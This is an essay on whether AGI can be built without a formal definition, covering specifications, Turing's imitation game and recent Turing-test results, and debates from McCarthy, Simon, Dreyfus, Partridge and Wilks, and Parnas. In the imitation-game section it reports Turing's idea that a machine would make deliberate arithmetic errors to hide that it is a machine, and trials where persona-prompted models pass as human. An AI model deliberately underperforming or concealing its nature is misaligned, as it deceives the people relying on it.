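# Can AGI be engineered without a formal definition? The specifications of general intelligence and what they have been used for

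## What a specification is and why AGI is said to lack one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that could take on many kinds of problem instead of the single kind its builders had in mind. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presents AGI as the ultimate goal of AI research. The Chinese company DeepSeek has the same aim, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

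Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) both start from the lack of an agreed definition. The complaint predates today's systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed "AGI is ill-defined" among the objections it heard most often (MIRI, 2013). In September 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and the president of OpenAI said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

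Critics argue that engineers cannot build, test or make safe something they cannot specify. Whether they are right depends on what a specification is and what people want when they ask for a "definition" of AGI.

### Sorting: a goal with a full specification

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that someone can check a given system against it. Sorting programs have a very clean one. Such a program takes a list of items and returns them in order: given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it should return 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. The specification in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving programs correct, has two clauses. A function *f* is a correct sorting program if, for every list *L*:

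- *f*(*L*) is in order, meaning that no item is greater than the one after it; and
- *f*(*L*) is a permutation of *L*, meaning that it contains the same items, each as many times as before.

Both clauses are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the order clause, and a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the permutation clause. Neither clause specifies a method, so programs that work in quite different ways can meet the specification.

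Anyone can check a single output against these clauses in moments. Checking the words "for every list" is harder, because there are infinitely many lists and trial runs can't cover them all. A programmer needs a proof for that, and the wording of the specification affects how hard the proof is. Software Foundations also gives a version of "in order" that compares every pair of positions instead of only neighbours. The two are logically equivalent, but the proof from the neighbour version is much easier.

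Even this specification is complete only for the properties its writers chose to include. It sets no limit on running time or memory, and it does not require stability, which means that equal items keep their original order. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) reports that most existing correctness proofs for mergesorts, a family of sorting programs, leave out stability.

Having a specification is also different from having shown that a program meets it. TimSort is a sorting method designed in 2002 for the programming language Python. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, by Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), recounts that its worst-case running time had been publicly stated long before anyone proved it, and reports a bug in the Java version that could make the program fail while running. *A bargain for mergesorts* describes another team's attempt to verify the Java code. That team found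 and repaired a bug that could send the program outside the bounds of its data, and proved the repair sound, but did not prove that the repaired program sorts. By then programmers had relied for years on TimSort, which mostly did what everybody knew it had to do.

### Chess, and "as capable as a person"

Chess has an equally clear criterion of success. Under *Article 1* of the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player wins by attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. *Article 5* also covers how a game ends, with checkmate ending it at once, and sets out when a game is lost by resignation or drawn. Two strangers who know the rules will agree on who won, but the winning condition doesn't help either of them find a good move. Someone who wants to build a strong chess program has to add a few details, such as an opponent, a number of games and a time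 limit, but these are easy to supply and agree on. Nobody needed a theory of chess talent to see that IBM's program Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Compare the goal of a machine "as capable as a person". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, finds at least three open parameters in the similar phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a mathematical preprint by a single author, makes the same point about "human-level" and shows what a complete statement would have to contain. He measures generality as average performance over a task distribution, the set of tasks that count together with the weight each one carries. For a finite list of tasks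 the formula is a weighted average:

*G* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*ᵢ is the system's score on task *i* under fixed limits on computing power, memory, time, attempts and tools, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that task. The weights add up to one.

Which system scores higher can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 95 on arithmetic and 40 on running a long project, while a person scores 60 and 90. With equal weights, the person leads by 75 to 67.5. If arithmetic gets four fifths of the weight, the machine leads by 84 to 66. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score that a system reaches on nearly all of the tasks by weight. If "nearly all" means 95%, the person leads by 60 to 40, even with the weights that favoured the machine.

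Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated task distribution, measure and budget are undefined rather than false. That seems right, but it applies only to incomplete claims. Anyone who specifies all three has a definite question. The trouble with AGI is that people specify them differently or not at all.

### Five things people call a definition

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "definition" itself, which people use for at least five separate things.

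| | What it is | Sorting | Chess program | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definition | An account of how people use the word | "Puts things in order" | "Plays chess" | "A machine as intelligent as a person" |
| Formal definition | A definition in mathematical terms that settles every case in principle, whether or not anyone can compute the answer | The two clauses above | The rules of legal play and checkmate | Several proposals, none agreed |
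| Specification | A statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check a given system against | The two clauses, with limits on time and memory if wanted | Win a match against a named opponent under stated conditions | Missing, according to the critics |
| Acceptance test | A procedure whose result decides whether a system meets the goal | A proof, or trials on chosen lists | The match | Many candidates, none agreed |
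| Training objective | The quantity that a learning algorithm raises or lowers numerically during training | None, if a person writes the program | Often the chance of winning, in programs that learn | For language models, chiefly the error in predicting the next word |

A project can have some of these without the others. "Sorts every list correctly" has a formal definition, but Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it does so. People still prove it for particular programs. A project can also have an acceptance test without a prior definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence must at the start mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* remarks that this left psychologists with tests they could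 score but no account of what the scores measured.

The training objective is the item most easily mistaken for the goal. In machine learning, programmers choose a training objective instead of writing the rules a system will follow. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers over many examples to improve its performance on that objective. A large language model is trained this way on an enormous body of text, and its basic task is to predict the next word. Next-word prediction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target capability, which is the ability the builders want the finished system to have. Here, that ability is something like giving useful answers to whatever a person may ask.

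In 2023, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things that no one had directly trained them to do, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Their argument rests on abilities that are not part of the training objective. *CAPE* (2025), a paper that proposes training models against written requirements, contrasts language models with ordinary software, which has specifications and test suites. Language models have benchmarks and records of which answers people prefer, but according to the paper, neither of these specifies a capability.

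A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by researchers to compare systems; Science News likens it to a student exam. It becomes an acceptance test only if someone sets a pass mark and others accept that passing means the goal is met. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, told Science News that the benchmark results companies report are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about what the models can do in the real world. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the test organiser's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning available from one step to the next.

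### Goals defined by extrapolation

Critics who call AGI a goal "defined by extrapolation" mean that its pursuers describe it as a continuation of something familiar, without stating an end point. The familiar thing is sometimes the current generation of systems. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the near future of AI, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and wrote that this required belief only in "straight lines on a graph". He also ranked successive OpenAI models by school age, from a preschooler for GPT-2 to a smart high-schooler for GPT-4. Notes from the Circus objects that the ranking assumes a single scale of intelligence with equal steps, whereas children go through a series of different changes during school.

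The objection is a good one against the school ages, but it is weaker against extrapolation in general. A battery maker who wants twice the energy per kilogram of today's cells is also extrapolating, and she will know when she has succeeded because her goal has a unit and a value, which "more intelligence" lacks. Aschenbrenner's job title comes closer to an end point, though it doesn't specify which researcher, how long the work lasts or how much help is given.

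Other descriptions define AGI by reference to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this wording and criticizes it for leaving out physical skills such as walking. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that because the list of human tasks is endless, a system with enough narrow abilities could nearly satisfy such a definition and still lack what its writers had in mind. Dropping the word "human" does not help. Majumdar observes that "any task whatever" would include problems that no computer can solve, and that once someone restricts the tasks, the definition depends entirely on the restriction.

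The range of tasks that AGI is meant to cover has also changed. According to Science News, the term at first included physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most people in the field narrowed it to what a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable part of that. *Pathways to AGI* adds that many definitions come from companies, which tend to include the strengths of their current models. A company that does this is basing its goal on what it has already built.

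### The argument and its three readings

Put together from the critics' separate statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. To engineer something is to work towards a specification and check the result against it.
2. Those who pursue AGI describe it as present systems plus more, or as whatever humans can do.
3. Neither description fixes the tasks, the comparison person, the conditions or the pass mark.
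4. So AGI has no specification.
5. Engineers cannot build, test or make safe what has no specification.
6. Therefore engineers cannot build AGI, test for it or make it safe.

The step to line 4 holds only if nobody has offered a better description than the two in line 2, but there are many other proposals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents several kinds, including a profile of ten mental abilities taken from psychology, the independent pursuit of complex goals, and large-scale economic impact. *Unsocial Intelligence* warns that sceptics risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. A critic can answer that rival proposals do not amount to a specification until the builders commit to one.

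The argument depends mostly on line 5, which combines three claims. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine-learning engineer quoted by Science News, makes two of them when he says that, because the goal is so poorly defined, there is "no roadmap for reaching it, nor reliable way to identify it".

The claim that an unspecified capability cannot be built can be tested against the record of what engineers have made. In its strict form, the claim is false if builders have ever obtained an ability that none of them had specified. Testing the milder claim, that a project without a specification will be slower or depend more on luck, would require comparing projects. The answer also depends on what counts as engineering. An ability that turns up as a by-product of training is built in one sense but merely found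 in another, so such examples will not persuade a critic who means "cannot be built on purpose".

**It cannot be recognised.** Someone could build a machine that meets every reasonable standard for AGI while others still dispute whether it does. Evidence on this point comes from checking whether independent tests agree about the same system, whether their scores carry over to work outside the test, and whether the verdict stays the same when the harness changes. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of measurement. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that machines had replaced labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and says others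 still need to repeat the exercise independently.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem "underspecification" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that vague goals lead to claims that no result could refute and to measurements with no clear tie to what they are supposed to measure.

In the abstract of a 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Testers have to know which harms to look for, under what conditions of use, and how much risk is acceptable. If they can specify these without a list of the machine's abilities, they do not need a specification of its capability to test its safety. But if the possible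 harms grow with the range of tasks, the safety test is incomplete without a list of those tasks. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined and well-scoped systems instead, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

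## Tests and predictions in place of a definition, 1950 to 1979

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, made the best-known early attempt to settle what would count as a thinking machine, and he refused to define thinking. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. He considered taking the meanings of "machine" and "think" from ordinary use, but objected that the answer would then come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game, and later in the paper called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

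### The imitation game

Turing's imitation game has three players. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, sits in another. The interrogator sends them both questions and tries to work out from their typed answers which of them is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in his 1950 paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. Researchers today usually run a simpler version, in which the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and tries to identify the person.

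Typed questions can cover almost any subject, and they keep looks, voice and strength out of the contest. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later argues that a machine playing the game well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So a machine does better at the game if it can hide that it is a machine as well as answer the questions.

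Turing saw that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that the objection would not matter if a machine could still play the game well. Passing is therefore supposed to be enough to show that a machine thinks, though a machine that fails might think too.

He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the game, points out that these figures are part of the prediction, not the criterion. People often mistake them for the pass mark. The criterion compares two error rates and doesn't specify how long the conversation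 lasts, how many interrogators take part or how skilled they are.

### Passing the test

People turned Turing's thought experiment into actual contests. One was the Loebner Prize, a competition for chat programs, which *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* counts among the "Turing-style tests". Large language models revived interest in such tests. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model instructed to play a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of the games against a machine.

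The most careful trials of the Turing test are by two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators on a public website judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with the prompt that worked best, to be human in 49.7% of games. They judged real people to be human in 66%. ELIZA, a rule-based chat program from the 1960s, was judged human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. GPT-3.5 is much more capable than ELIZA, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test ranks intelligence. When interrogators explained their decisions, they mostly cited linguistic style (35%) and social or emotional traits (27%). In a later two-player trial, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

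Two-player games are easier for the machine because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the third player in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. Each interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and after five minutes had to choose the person. A separate replication allowed fifteen minutes. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them undergraduates at the university and the rest paid volunteers recruited online. The researchers gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, with instructions to adopt a particular human character and style.

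The middle column below gives the university's figures for how often interrogators judged the program to be the human. The last column is 100% minus that figure, for comparison with Turing's forecast of 70%.

| Program | Chosen as the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
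| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a score of at least 50% as a pass, since interrogators are then doing no better than chance, and report that three current systems reached it when suitably prompted. GPT-4.5 met that standard only when instructed to adopt a persona. It met the threshold in Turing's forecast with or without the persona, about a quarter of a century later than he expected. Whether the model passes therefore depends on which threshold a reader takes from Turing's 1950 paper and on the instructions people write for it.

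The result is good evidence that some language models can imitate people in short conversations, but much weaker evidence that they are intelligent. The experimenters doubt that the test measures intelligence. Benjamin Bergen told the university that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He added that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

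A defender of Turing can fairly reply that five minutes with an undergraduate interrogator is a much weaker test than he had in mind. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and he wanted answers that held up under sustained questioning. Expert interrogators with several hours would set a far harder test, but Turing never fixed those conditions. As an acceptance test, the game therefore gives a clear score without agreement on what the score is for. Anyone who rejects the five-minute result has to supply new conditions, which others can reject in turn.

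### The Dartmouth conjecture

Five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months studying artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

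The conjecture is about what could be specified one day, and the proposers didn't claim to have the descriptions already. They suggested that thinking consists largely of manipulating words by rules, but wrote that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples. They could define several types of abstraction distinctly and others "less distinctly". They also set no test for when the whole project had succeeded.

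Turing had also wanted his game to admit a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it largely by experiment. He went on to admit only digital computers, but he did so to exclude human beings, including one that biologists might grow from a single cell. If the Dartmouth conjecture is true, engineers could build intelligence by describing it, though the description might be hard to find. If it is false, they could still reach intelligence by trial and error. In either case, someone would need a way to recognise the result.

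### Problems that come with a test

McCarthy, one of the four proposers, had already worked out how a test can help a builder. *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run for ever.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and McCarthy assumed that one could carry out any such test. This let him state every well-defined problem in the same form. Write *f*ₘ(*n*) for the output of machine number *m* when its input is *n*. Solving a problem then means finding, for a given *m* and a wanted output *r*, some *n* for which

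*f*ₘ(*n*) = *r*

Here *n* is the proposed solution, *f*ₘ is the test and *r* is the result that means "correct".

A search that tries each *n* can solve every problem of this form that has a solution. The test may never finish on some wrong candidate, so the search cannot wait for one test to finish before starting the next. Instead, it runs the test on the first candidate for one step, then on the first two candidates for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every candidate eventually gets as much time as its test needs, so the search will find a solution if there is one. Otherwise it goes on for ever, because no general procedure can tell in every case that no solution exists.

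The method is far too slow to use in practice. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. Even on the easy sorting task, it takes too long. A person can sort twenty playing cards in a minute, but twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 77 years to try them all.

McCarthy attributed the difficulty to the lack of any notion of partial success. Searching is much easier with some sign of getting close, and a test that only confirms correct answers gives none. He suggested trying methods on simpler problems first and using the structure of the problem, but conceded that it was unclear how to proceed. No single machine could be the fastest on every problem either, because a trivial machine that always guesses the same number beats all others whenever that number is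 the answer. McCarthy recalled in his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982) that he had written the paper in 1952 and that the idea "didn't seem promising" even then, since it used no knowledge of the world.

A precise test, such as the winning condition in chess, may give no practical help in finding a solution, so defining AGI first might not help engineers build it. Human-level intelligence also doesn't meet McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem. He noted that some worthwhile problems don't meet it, for instance when answers are more or less satisfactory and nobody can tell in reasonable time whether a better one exists. The imitation game doesn't meet it either, because the result depends on people's guesses and no machine can compute it.

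In the same paper, McCarthy briefly attempted the definition that Turing had declined to give. He suggested that a machine should perhaps count as thinking if and only if the most concise description of its behaviour includes statements such as that it now believes Pythagoras' theorem. A gramophone record of the proof would not qualify. But he did not explain how to determine which description is the most concise, so the definition could not be used as a test.

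### Simon on ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought engineers could manage without a complete definition. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed what people require of a well-structured problem. Such a problem should have a definite criterion for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver should be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the possible moves and all the relevant knowledge. If the solution involves acting on the world, the solver's representation of the world should be accurate. All of this should take only a practicable amount of computation.

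Almost no problem meets the whole list. Even chess does not. The best move is well defined in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program chooses the move that leads to the position with the highest approximate score, and that move may lose the game. The program also faces a new problem each time the opponent does something unforeseen. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and came close to saying that problems are well structured only after someone has prepared them for a solver.

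Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. An architect who doesn't use a standard plan starts with little more than the family's size and a budget. Nobody could list beforehand all the materials and shapes the architect might consider. The architect discovers new requirements while working on each part. Thinking about heating, for example, leads to a target of 70 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest weather to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-defined problem, although the job as a whole was never precisely stated. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The admirals described the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted in general terms, and about fourteen departments worked out the rest.

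This is a serious difficulty for the claim that engineers cannot build what they have not specified. Houses and battleships are counterexamples if the claim requires a full specification at the outset. Critics can instead require only that the specification be complete by the end, but even that is doubtful for Simon's architect, who may forget some of the early requirements and never think of others.

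However, the comparison helps the builders of AGI less than it seems to. Architects know what the parts of a house are, and they can learn what each part must do from handbooks, specialists and long experience. The client can inspect the finished building and point out its faults. In 1973 nobody had a comparable list of the parts of general intelligence and their requirements. Simon expected a machine to find the relevant requirements in a very large memory, much as the architect does, and saw no reason to think that new kinds of mechanism were necessary. He admitted that researchers had little experience of building such memories, and he left perception out of the paper. This part of his case was a forecast, and critics had been attacking such forecasts for years.

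### The first-step fallacy

In 1957 Simon told an audience that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in the visible future they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began his critique with these claims in the 1960s. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books noted that he went on to collect many more examples of small early successes that led to overconfidence. The review describes this pattern in two research programmes, one that imitated the methods people use, in work on mathematical problems and translation, and another that tried to get intelligent behaviour by any means that worked.

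The most quoted prediction is attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

Dreyfus credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy" behind such forecasts, the mistake of treating early success as evidence of eventual completion. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) argues that first-step thinking has a successful last step built into it. Anyone who calls a program the first step towards AI has already assumed that a path leads from one to the other. In this view, Dreyfus wrote elsewhere, "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb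 a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). The first of several fallacies she lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone had hailed as a step towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she identifies common sense as the obstacle that forecasters keep overlooking.

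This is sound as a criticism of an inference. The fact that programs can now do some of what minds do implies that more work will produce the rest only if the remaining work resembles the work already done. The early successes cannot show this by themselves, because they would look the same whether or not the approach could go further. Support has to come from somewhere else, such as a theory of what intelligence requires or a measured trend that bears on the goal itself.

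Simon's chess forecast failed in 1967, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later, so a failed forecast doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. The fallacy was the confidence about the date and the route. Simon's larger forecast, about the whole range of the human mind, had no list of tasks and no date, so no result could have settled it as clearly.

The monkey comparison also assumes that critics of AI know how far away the goal is. People know that climbing trees will not reach the moon because they know how far away the moon is and roughly how tall trees grow, but nobody in 1957 knew the corresponding distance for intelligence. Without that knowledge, neither optimists nor critics can show whether a chess program is a step towards general intelligence. A critic who wants to show that it isn't needs a separate argument that some necessary ability lies beyond the methods in use.

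Dreyfus offered such arguments, and they met a hostile reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked in particular his argument that a digital computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. The memo's table of contents has a heading for the "Empirical and A Priori Components" of Dreyfus's theses, a distinction that is useful beyond their dispute. "Today's programs lack common sense" is an empirical claim, which a better program could make obsolete. But no number of failed forecasts can establish that no program could ever have common sense, because that claim covers all possible programs.

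## The 1980s dispute over building AI without a specification

Simon let designers begin before they had a complete statement of their problem. Many computer scientists of the 1980s considered this bad practice in software. Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks, of New Mexico State University, defended it for AI in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* (1986). They contrasted two ways of writing a program. SPIV ("specify, prove, implement, verify") was the ideal of academic software engineering. RUDE ("run, understand, debug, edit") was their name for the traditional working method of AI, a kind of "hacking" that they thought sound but badly in need of discipline.

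### One task, two methods

Take a small program that reads a sentence about two women and decides which of them "she" refers to. A programmer following SPIV would go through four steps:

1. **Specify.** Write down exactly what the program must return, for example "the woman named most recently before the word *she*".
2. **Prove.** Choose a method, such as reading backwards from "she" and stopping at the first woman's name, and prove that it always gives the specified result.
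3. **Implement.** Write the method in a programming language.
4. **Verify.** Check that the finished code really carries out the method.

Given "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", the program returns Maria, which is right. It also returns Maria for "Anna apologised to Maria because she had broken a vase", where nearly every reader would choose Anna. The program is still correct in the SPIV sense because it meets its specification, but the specification is wrong about English.

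A programmer using RUDE might start from the same rough program but would then repeat a cycle:

1. **Run.** Try the program on many sentences, and notice that it blames Maria for the vase.
2. **Understand.** Work out why. People usually apologise for things they did themselves, and the program has no information about apologies.
3. **Debug.** Trace the fault to the rule that always picks the nearest name, and think of a repair, such as choosing the person who apologises.
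4. **Edit.** Change the program, then run it again.

The next sentence might be "Anna apologised to Maria because she was upset". The repaired program decides that "she" is Anna, but Maria is at least as likely, so the programmer cannot mark the answer right or wrong. Partridge and Wilks thought this was normal for language. They wanted programmers to ask whether an output was adequate in its context instead of whether it was correct.

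Few working programmers proved anything about their code, so Partridge and Wilks also described a method weaker than SPIV, called SAT. It drops the proof but keeps a complete specification and requires that every run be clearly right or wrong. The pronoun program fails both conditions. They also doubted that a quick prototype would solve the problem, because programmers who build one and then specify the real system are assuming that one round of exploration will teach them enough.

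### Why AI problems resist specification

Partridge and Wilks held that SPIV works only if the cases a program must handle form a decidable set, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine in a finite time whether any given case belongs. They argued that the meaningful sentences of a language do not form such a set, because speakers in everyday conversation will come up with meaningful sentences that any given description leaves out. They also pointed out that nobody could name a useful AI program that people trusted because someone had proved it correct.

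This is a strong argument against finishing the rulebook before starting work, but a weaker argument that no rulebook could exist, since each new sentence shows only that one particular description was incomplete. Partridge and Wilks called the hope of eventually formalising such problems "quite demonstrably wrong", but the argument alone doesn't establish that. Programmers can also specify part of a task. For example, the pronoun program must at least return one of the two names quickly enough to be useful.

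One difficulty with RUDE is that the cycle has no natural end. Partridge and Wilks suggested treating a program as adequate when it has no major inadequacies, but someone still has to decide which inadequacies are major. They also wanted ways to stop a program from growing more disordered with each edit, and admitted that a version of RUDE that yields reliable, maintainable software was "not close at hand". Their method answered people who said that nobody could build AI programs without a specification, but it was much less useful for deciding whether a program was finished or safe. Machine learning later took over much of the editing.

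### Dijkstra and Hoare on correctness

The best-known defenders of proof were the computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare. In passages that Partridge and Wilks quote, Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that a convincing proof is the only effective way to significantly raise confidence in a program, and that programmers should develop the program and its proof together. In 1981 he said that an old-style program differs from a new one as a conjecture differs from a proven theorem. That year, Hoare said that an unclear specification is one of the surest signs of a deficient program, and that programmers must remove both faults before a project begins.

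The case for requiring a specification rests on the limits of testing. Trial runs cannot cover every possible input to a sorting program, for example, and a programmer who doesn't know what a program should do cannot interpret its tests. Dijkstra complained in 1976 that ill-defined systems made the notion of a correct program "void".

Dijkstra's 1972 forecast that people would be able to build systems almost free of bugs before the decade was over did not come true. The computer scientist David Gries, whose 1981 textbook had a preface by Dijkstra, conceded that programmers had so far used the formal approach successfully only on small programs. Slides by Bowen (2025) describe formal methods as still little used in practice except where safety or security is at stake. This exception partly supports Dijkstra and Hoare, because those are the cases in which people most need to know that a program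 is correct.

Dijkstra's answer to people with problems too messy to specify was that programmers should take on only intellectually manageable problems, though he expected many that seemed intractable to break into manageable parts. Partridge and Wilks thought this could mean for AI either that nobody should attempt its less tractable problems or that researchers should work out the missing formalisms before writing programs. They rejected the second view and left the first open, though they expected AI researchers to resist it.

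The computer scientist Roger Needham thought AI needed no special method. In *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, Partridge (2010) summarises Needham's view that AI is much like chemical engineering, and that its practitioners should get on with the work and stop worrying about foundations. Partridge and Wilks also mentioned a suggestion that SPIV and SAT might not suit much of ordinary software either. If so, starting without a specification does not distinguish AI from other programming that people manage to do.

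### Parnas on missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a panel on the programme's computing and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

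The software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether they had hit. Parnas listed several things its programmers could not know in advance:

- how enemy warheads and decoys would behave in flight, since the enemy could change them as late as the day of the battle;
- which computers, sensors and communication links would survive the attack;
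- how many computing tasks the system would have to run at once, even in the worst case;
- which sensors and weapons it would have to control, since their designs would keep changing for years.

Simon's architect also starts without all the requirements, but can ask the client or look at the site. Designers of a missile defence system could not get all the missing facts this way, because the enemy held some of them and others would not exist until the battle began.

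Testing could not make up for this. Parnas described ordinary programming as a trial-and-error craft, in which companies release software once new errors turn up slowly enough. Even after release, programmers keep fixing it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But nobody could test the software in a realistic nuclear attack, and a real war would be over before anyone could fix it.

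Proof would not help either, because the programmers had no specification to prove the software against, and any specification they wrote might itself be wrong or incomplete. Parnas concluded that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that nobody could ever be confident that it would work.

Parnas devoted one essay to AI because some people hoped it would solve the problem of writing missile-defense software. He distinguished two meanings of the term. "AI-1" was the use of computers on problems that previously required human intelligence. Parnas had seen excellent work of this kind but found no special technique behind it, and he noted that the meaning changes because people stop calling a problem AI once they understand how a program solves it. "AI-2" was a set of techniques in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and encode them.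 He considered this dangerous because the experts' rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, programmers add another whenever a case goes wrong, and nobody can predict when the program will next fail. He also did not think any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

This is very close to an attack on RUDE, although Parnas agreed with Partridge and Wilks that programmers often cannot know all the requirements beforehand. Parnas drew a different conclusion because he was considering a system that had to work on its first real use.

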